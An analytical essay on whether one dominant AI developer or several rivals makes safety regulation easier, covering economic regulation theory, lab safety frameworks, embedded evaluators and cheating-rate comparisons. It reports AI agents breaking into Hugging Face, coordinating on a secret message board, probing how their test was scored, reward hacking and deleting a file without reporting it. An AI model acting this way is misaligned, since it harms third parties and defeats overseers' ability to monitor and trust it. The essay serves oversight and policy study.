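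Michael Spence, another economist, showed in 1975 that a monopolist can also set quality too low or too high. When deciding whether to improve quality, a company that charges everyone the same price gives most weight to the customers closest to leaving, because they limit what it can charge. The benefit to society depends on how much its customers value the improvement on average.

Suppose a safety feature costs $10 per customer. Half the customers are hospitals that would pay $30 for it, and half are hobbyists who would pay $5 and leave if the price rose by more. The feature is worth $17.50 on average, but the company leaves it out because it can add only $5 to the price without losing the hobbyists. If the customers closest to leaving would pay $12 and the others $2, the company would add the feature even though it was worth $7 on average.

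Spence's result concerns only the safety that customers notice and will pay for. Neither group of customers in the example has a reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack, so the result doesn't establish that a dominant AI firm would make its products less safe than society wants.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a voluntary framework for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop or release. All three frameworks contain clauses that let rivals' behaviour affect the decision. These clauses give some indication of how each company might behave with and without a lead.

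OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches its High threshold for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. When OpenAI introduced the current version in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still applying the existing one in September.

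Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) includes the capabilities and safeguards of other public models in its ordinary test of whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". For models that could speed up AI research, the test of deployment safeguards doesn't mention rivals, but the test of security against theft does. The company may accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

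When companies with similar models judge risk this way, each can use the others' models as an excuse and conclude that its own release adds little danger. A company far ahead of the others can't do this, because no similar model is available for comparison. A wide lead would therefore remove one justification for weaker safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although neither clause requires a company to take extra care because it is ahead.

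Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for extra care when the company has a wide lead. Under version 3.4, in force since July, this applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

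Anthropic's first policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its rivals were doing. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. Its board and its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks.

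The requirement for clear evidence of a lead may matter more than the promise to delay. Since companies keep their newest models private, Anthropic will rarely know for certain that nobody else is close. It also decides for itself whether the requirement has been met. A leader that wanted to continue could honestly say it wasn't sure of its lead.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

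On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company thought the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their defences.

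The launch partners that Anthropic (2026) named were mostly large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Google was also on the list, although it competes with Anthropic in frontier AI. About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more and reported that the early partners had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

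Anthropic's lead is harder to measure. WaveSpeed, a vendor that wrote about the launch, reported that the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a large jump, but it compares two Anthropic models, and on mathematics rather than hacking. A better clue is OpenAI's statement on 7 August, four months after the Mythos announcement, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The two companies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a lead of months at most.

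Others, including the programmer Simon Willison, expected the gap to close quickly. On the day of the announcement, Willison still considered the restriction justified because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). In a cybersecurity plan published within weeks, OpenAI instead argued that such capabilities would soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, so trusted defenders should get wider access to AI tools.

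The strictest limits lasted nine weeks. Anthropic had said "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", and instead it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, according to the website mythos.one. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards in some fields. Anthropic later divided the security programme into three levels of access, and security teams can apply for them.

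Anthropic used its lead to give defenders a head start, and the 10,000 flaws suggest that the time was useful. But the restriction applied only to customers, and Anthropic had a new generation of models ready two months later, so it doesn't appear to have paused development. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it delayed deployment while its internal capability kept growing. Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction, since the July version has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

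Commercial pressure may have affected how long the limits lasted. On 2 June, one day after making public its plans to sell shares on the stock market, Anthropic promised all customers models of this class within weeks (9to5Mac, *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*, 2026). The timing doesn't establish that the planned share sale led to the promise, and the company may have just finished the safeguards that sent risky requests to another model.

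### Leaders that hurried and a close rival that slowed down

OpenAI after GPT-4 comes closest to contradicting the idea that a wide lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since that model's release. But OpenAI lost its wide lead over the same period, so the shorter reviews may have been a response to that. If so, the case supports the idea, but it also shows that OpenAI became less cautious when competition increased.

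Investors can push a leader to hurry even when rivals are far behind. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and were under pressure to justify those valuations with better models. Mills also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on AI expansion will exceed $7 trillion over five years. A dominant firm would find it easier to earn back its share of that money, but its lenders and shareholders would still expect a return.

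OpenAI is also the clearest recent case of a company slowing down without a wide lead. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In August, after the warning about Astra, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made new monitoring, which takes roughly 20% extra computing power, compulsory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had run the escaped model without this monitoring because it had underestimated the model.

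A serious incident and a rule OpenAI had already adopted, rather than a lead, seem to have prompted the pause. The rule required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical threshold, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground.

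## What a regulator can find out about a single firm

OpenAI decided on its August pause itself. A government that wanted to order a pause would have to know what was happening inside the company, which should be easier with only one company to watch. Inspectors would have one set of data centres to visit and one safety team to question. A regulator with sixty specialists could assign them all to a dominant firm. If there were three equal developers, it could assign only twenty to each, and each group would have to learn a different set of tools, training methods and records.

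Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected natural monopolies in AI and suggested that governments may need to regulate them like public utilities, with standards for price, safety, reliability and disclosure. They also thought that a producer in a concentrated market might be better able to take safety risks into account, because it would be under less pressure to race.

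Inspecting even one company takes a lot of work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about a week of the agents' activity. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator that did this at several companies would need several such teams. Their salaries would be small compared with the industry's spending, but qualified people are scarce, and that is the main reason it would help to have only one company to inspect.

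### What it costs not to know

A company knows more than its regulator about what a safety test costs, how long it takes and how dangerous the model is, however many inspectors the regulator has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that this information asymmetry makes it hard for scientists outside the AI companies to take part effectively in discussions about safety standards.

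Economists have studied the same problem in companies such as electricity and telephone monopolies. In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how a regulator should treat a monopolist whose costs it can't observe. Suppose a regulator wants an AI company to run a new safety test before selling a model. The test costs either $10 million or $30 million. The company knows which, but the regulator considers both equally likely. It lets the company recover the cost through a charge on customers, and has to decide how large the total charge may be:

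- If it allows $10 million, a company with the expensive test would lose $20 million and would rather not sell the model.
- If it allows $30 million, the company will run the test in either case. But if the test is cheap, the company keeps 30 − 10 = $20 million.

A company with a cheap test has no reason to tell the regulator, which cannot see the company's true costs. The $20 million the company gains as a result is called its information rent.

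The regulator can avoid paying the rent only by risking the loss of a worthwhile model. Suppose the tested model is worth $40 million to the public before anyone pays for the test. With the higher charge, the public gains 40 − 30 = $10 million. With the lower charge, it has an even chance of gaining $30 million or nothing, which averages $15 million. A regulator that cared only about the public's gain would therefore choose the lower charge, even though half the time the public would lose a model worth more than its test cost. The higher charge is better only when the model is worth more than $50 million.

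The regulator can compromise by offering the company a choice. It can run the full test and collect $20 million, or run half the test, at half the cost, and collect $15 million. If testing is expensive, the company takes the half test and breaks even. If testing is cheap, it earns $10 million either way, so it has no reason to avoid the full test. This reduces the rent from $20 million to $10 million, but a company with high costs does only half the testing. In Baron and Myerson's theory, the regulator generally accepts less output from a high-cost firm so that it can pay less to a low-cost one. Reduced testing could be dangerous in AI, where the models that are hardest to test may also be the riskiest.

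Starting in 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory to cases in which the regulator can audit what the company spent. An audit can establish that a test cost $30 million, but not whether the company could have done it for $10 million by trying harder. A company has no reason to save money if the regulator refunds every dollar, but it keeps whatever it saves if the regulator pays a fixed sum. Laffont and Tirole's solution is again to offer a choice of contracts, in which efficient firms accept a fixed sum and firms that expect high costs accept a partial refund. The regulator has the same difficulty with time, because a company that asks for three months to run a test can always use all three, even if it needs less.

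A false report would be riskier if the regulator also supervised a second company with similar costs, because it could compare their reports. If both companies can run the test for $10 million but one asks for $30 million and the other for $10 million, the regulator has reason to investigate. It can also base each company's charge on the other's reported cost, a form of yardstick comparison, so that neither gains by exaggerating its own. These comparisons fail if the companies' costs differ or if the companies agree to exaggerate together.

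### Capture by one firm or by several

A company with an information rent also has a reason to keep its regulator ignorant. In the example, it would spend up to $20 million to stop the regulator from learning that the test is cheap. Laffont and Tirole used this reasoning in 1991 to explain regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Vipra and Korinek list increased capture among the possible harms of a concentrated AI market. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency can depend on a company in ordinary ways.

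A regulator needs staff who understand how frontier models are built. If only one company built them, almost everyone with that experience would have worked there, and some of the regulator's employees would hope to go back. The pool is already small. In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, academic researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez write that the people who know the technology best are almost all inside the leading companies. With several developers, a regulator could at least send a former employee of one company to inspect another.

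The regulator also has to learn about the technology from the company, including which tests are worth running. Asawa and Gonzalez object that the companies decide who gets access, what outsiders may examine and how much they may publish. METR isn't a regulator, but it also depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that a harsh report on the July incident might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this concern influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that upsets one of today's developers can still work with another, but it would have no alternative if a single dominant firm withdrew its access.

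When there is only one company, its regulator also has no rival firm to warn it. A competitor's engineers can recognise an implausible safety claim, and their employer has a commercial reason to report it. Competition can also make companies more open. When Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

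But a group of companies can capture a regulator too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and then use it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had allowed no new major airline since its creation in 1938. The existing airlines competed for passengers, but they all benefited from keeping newcomers out. Asawa and Gonzalez see a similar danger in AI, where the leading companies could use arguments about safety, even sincere ones, to obtain rules that limit competition.

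The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that how easily a group can organise to influence a regulator depends on its size. Suppose a weaker safety rule would be worth $90 million to the industry, and lobbying for it costs $25 million. A single firm would gain $65 million. With three equal firms, each would receive $30 million of the benefit, so any one of them could pay for all the lobbying and still gain $5 million. With ten equal firms, each would receive only $9 million, so they would have to organise a joint campaign. Two or three strong developers may therefore be almost as likely as one to capture a regulator when their interests agree. Having several developers helps more when their interests conflict, because each then has a reason to point out flaws in what the others tell the regulator.

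### What embedded assessors can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and embedded assessors can examine both.

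On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

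These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report's internal version to work from, and Anthropic had the right to stop publication, though it didn't use that right and redacted nothing.

Even limited reviews have found errors. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests.

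With more access, METR learned more than it could publish. In November it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

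Anthropic's public and private evidence differed in an important way. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

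A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because this could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A dominant firm with no close rival would find it harder to justify secrecy on grounds of competition, although it could still cite foreign competitors or thieves.

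OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

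Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the agreement must let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

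Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person and any request for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

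| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

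NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The limit on internal-only models is especially important because one of the models in the July incident was an internal prototype. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce could study such a model and warn the board committee but couldn't tell the public what it found.

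Evaluators can also depend on the companies they evaluate for money. METR and Transluce accept no fees for their work at OpenAI, although the company covers their computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make an evaluator less dependent on each company, but it requires several companies to contribute. If one firm dominated, only a government or outside donors could fund an evaluator independently of it.

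### What the European Commission can demand

All these assessors work at the companies' invitation. The European Commission, by contrast, has had legal powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

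The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false or misleading answers. Such a fine can make a developer much less tempted to seek an information rent by giving false answers. For a company with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the maximum would be about $390 million. A false report that gained the company $20 million would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection and a full fine was below about 5% (20/390). But a regulator with no similar company for comparison may find false reports harder to detect.

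The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is less certain that the Commission could inspect an unreleased prototype like the one involved in July.

### Who disclosed the July 2026 incident

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI itself did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July.

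| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | That its own agents were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account with evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents' secret message board, and activity dating back to May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report, including its failure to notice the attack |
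| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another research group | A 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together and why |

METR's outside investigation changed the public's understanding of the incident by finding that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers. The incident was much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

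OpenAI still decided what METR could investigate. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more complete data when they pointed out gaps.

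A legal duty to report incidents would not have led OpenAI to warn anyone earlier, because the company didn't know there was anything to report. The first public disclosure came from Hugging Face, whose systems had been attacked and which had no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. Hugging Face is not a competing frontier developer, so the case is evidence for the value of independent companies in general rather than of close rivals. Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant developer might expand into neighbouring markets. If that developer also owned the platforms its agents were likely to attack, the public might have to wait for it to disclose an incident.

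## Comparing developers with one another

An investigation like METR's can show what happened inside one company, but not whether a competent rival would have done better. To judge that, a regulator has to look at other companies doing the same job.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, turned this idea into a way of regulating prices. To give monopolies a reason to cut their costs, Shleifer proposed paying each firm according to the costs of identical firms, such as water companies that serve different towns. With N firms, the rule is

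price for one firm = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (N − 1)

The firm's own cost isn't in the formula, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

Suppose four AI companies run the same safety test at costs of $10 million, $12 million, $14 million and $16 million, and the regulator lets each one charge its customers the average cost of the other three. The company with the highest cost can charge (10 + 12 + 14)/3 = $12 million, so it loses $4 million. If it claimed that the test cost $30 million, it would still receive $12 million, and each rival's charge would rise by about $4.7 million. But if it cut the cost of the test by $3 million, it would keep the whole saving.

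In Shleifer's model, every firm therefore cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society. Identical firms end up with identical costs, so none earns an information rent. Real companies differ, but the method still works if the regulator can observe the differences and allow for them. Shleifer compares it to Medicare, the American public health insurer, which pays hospitals a standard amount for each type of case.

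### A yardstick for cheating

The formula also works for safety if failure rates replace costs. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares AI models on 17 tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

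Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. The rates go from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Applying Shleifer's formula to one model from each of four developers gives these yardsticks:

| Developer and model | Cheating rate | Average of the other three | Median of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 21.0% | 8.0% |
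| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

A regulator could fine a company for each point its cheating rate is above its yardstick and reward it for each point below. No company could loosen its own yardstick by doing badly. A flat fine for every point of cheating would give the same incentive to improve, so the yardstick is mainly useful for showing what rate companies can achieve.

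When developers are compared with the average of their competitors, one company with a very high rate can make all the others look careful, as Google's row shows. Google's rate is ten times OpenAI's, yet it is 10.6 points better than the average of the other three because SpaceXAI's rate is so high. It is 3.9 points worse than their median, or middle value.

If there were only one developer, there would be no other rates to add up and N − 1 would be zero, so the formula would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

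### What a reader can infer from one figure

If Google had been the only developer and had published its 8.0% cheating rate, a reader couldn't have told whether the model was prone to cheating or the tasks were unusually tempting. OpenAI's model cheated a tenth as often on the same tasks, so the tasks alone don't explain Google's rate.

A single company that reported only on itself could also pick the most flattering way to count cheating, and nobody could correct for that without results from other companies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists several estimates of cheating on cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Part of the gap arises because NIST divided by all runs, while the other two studies divided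 by successful runs.

Gray Swan avoids this problem by giving every model the same 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. The results are still imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, so a difference of one place in the ranking means little. But the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too big to be due to chance.

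Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. If a detector missed the same share of every model's cheating, the ranking would still be correct, but a model whose cheating was harder to detect would rank too high. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the items harder for outsiders to check.

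Gray Swan has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It sells them private evaluations, and its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control.

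The results don't appear to favour business partners. Gray Swan developed 12 further tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's newest models did best on that test, with attack success rates as low as 2.3%. OpenAI and Google could therefore learn from each other, and a regulator could ask both to match the better result on each test. Another group should still repeat the cheating test, given Kolter's position at OpenAI.

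### Other ways of comparing developers

Some comparisons measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use, so a company that fell short would find it hard to argue that the standard was impractical.

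The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, including policies such as safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collect public documents, test results and survey answers, and seven experts then grade each company. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

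These grades depend more on judgement than Gray Swan's percentages do. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also takes its own position on AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The evidence only goes up to 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

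The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 based only on what they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, IBM, which is not a frontier developer, scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Disclosing a lot doesn't make a model safe, but it gives outsiders more information to compare.

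The developers have also tested each other directly. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic ran its own tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its usual safeguards for the other. They published the results that August:

- OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but also made more mistakes.
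- The Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted some attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated requests for help with drugs and weapons.
- Every model except o3 flattered or agreed with users too much to some degree.

OpenAI warned against reading the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. The exchange was still useful because each company brought tests the other had not written. A dominant firm would have no outside team with the same experience of building frontier models.

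Competition also made the exchange fragile. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

### Whether a poor ranking changes a company's conduct

The transparency index offers the clearest evidence that comparing developers can lead them to disclose more, at least for a while. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, seven months later. The researchers had asked developers for reports, and each developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, which used harder indicators and included different companies. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier gain clearly didn't last.

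The safety index is less encouraging. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's grade rose. Four companies' grades fell, including that of xAI, which dropped from fourth place to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, but several developers updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so Meta may have been responding more to the law than to the index.

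Rankings can make a request more specific. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* urged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Because OpenAI had already published its policy, Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that no frontier developer could do so.

Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety, but the tracker is too new to have had much effect. In Shleifer's scheme, a firm that compares poorly loses money immediately because the regulator uses the comparison to set the firm's price, whereas a low AI ranking hurts a developer only if customers, investors or officials act on it.

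### When every developer has the same fault

A yardstick measures only differences between developers, so it can't detect a fault they all share. If all four companies in the table had cheating rates of 30%, each would match its yardstick exactly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to break the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers use similar training methods, so they are likely to share other faults too.

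Companies could also agree to keep their standards low. Suppose all four kept their cheating rates at 20%, so nobody paid a fine. If one of them broke the agreement and cut its rate to 5%, it would earn a reward for being 15 points below its yardstick. The yardstick for each of the others would fall to (20 + 20 + 5)/3 = 15%, leaving them 5 points above it. Each company would therefore be tempted to break the agreement, but two or three companies could watch one another more easily than ten could.

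Competing developers can all lower their standards without agreeing to do so. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds. A regulator that compared each company only with the other three would have found nothing unusual.

Publishing a test also gives developers a reason to train for it. OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra may be an example. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Astra with Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In a test that gave the models a chance to misbehave, the rate of misbehavior fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra, but in realistic work settings Astra was only two to three times better. The post argues that OpenAI had corrected particular failures without fixing the underlying problem.

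OpenAI has given a more favourable account of the tests. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests the company had built after training, too late to influence that training. But OpenAI also acknowledged in the revision that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Comparing developers on private tests, as Gray Swan does, makes it harder for them to train models specifically for those tests, but they can still train on similar tasks.

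Even the highest-rated company may not be safe enough. Anthropic leads the safety index with a C+, and no company scored higher than D+ for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in real work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would cheat eight times a day at a business that gave it 1,000 tasks a day. The real rate is probably lower, since Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat.

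### What could replace rivals

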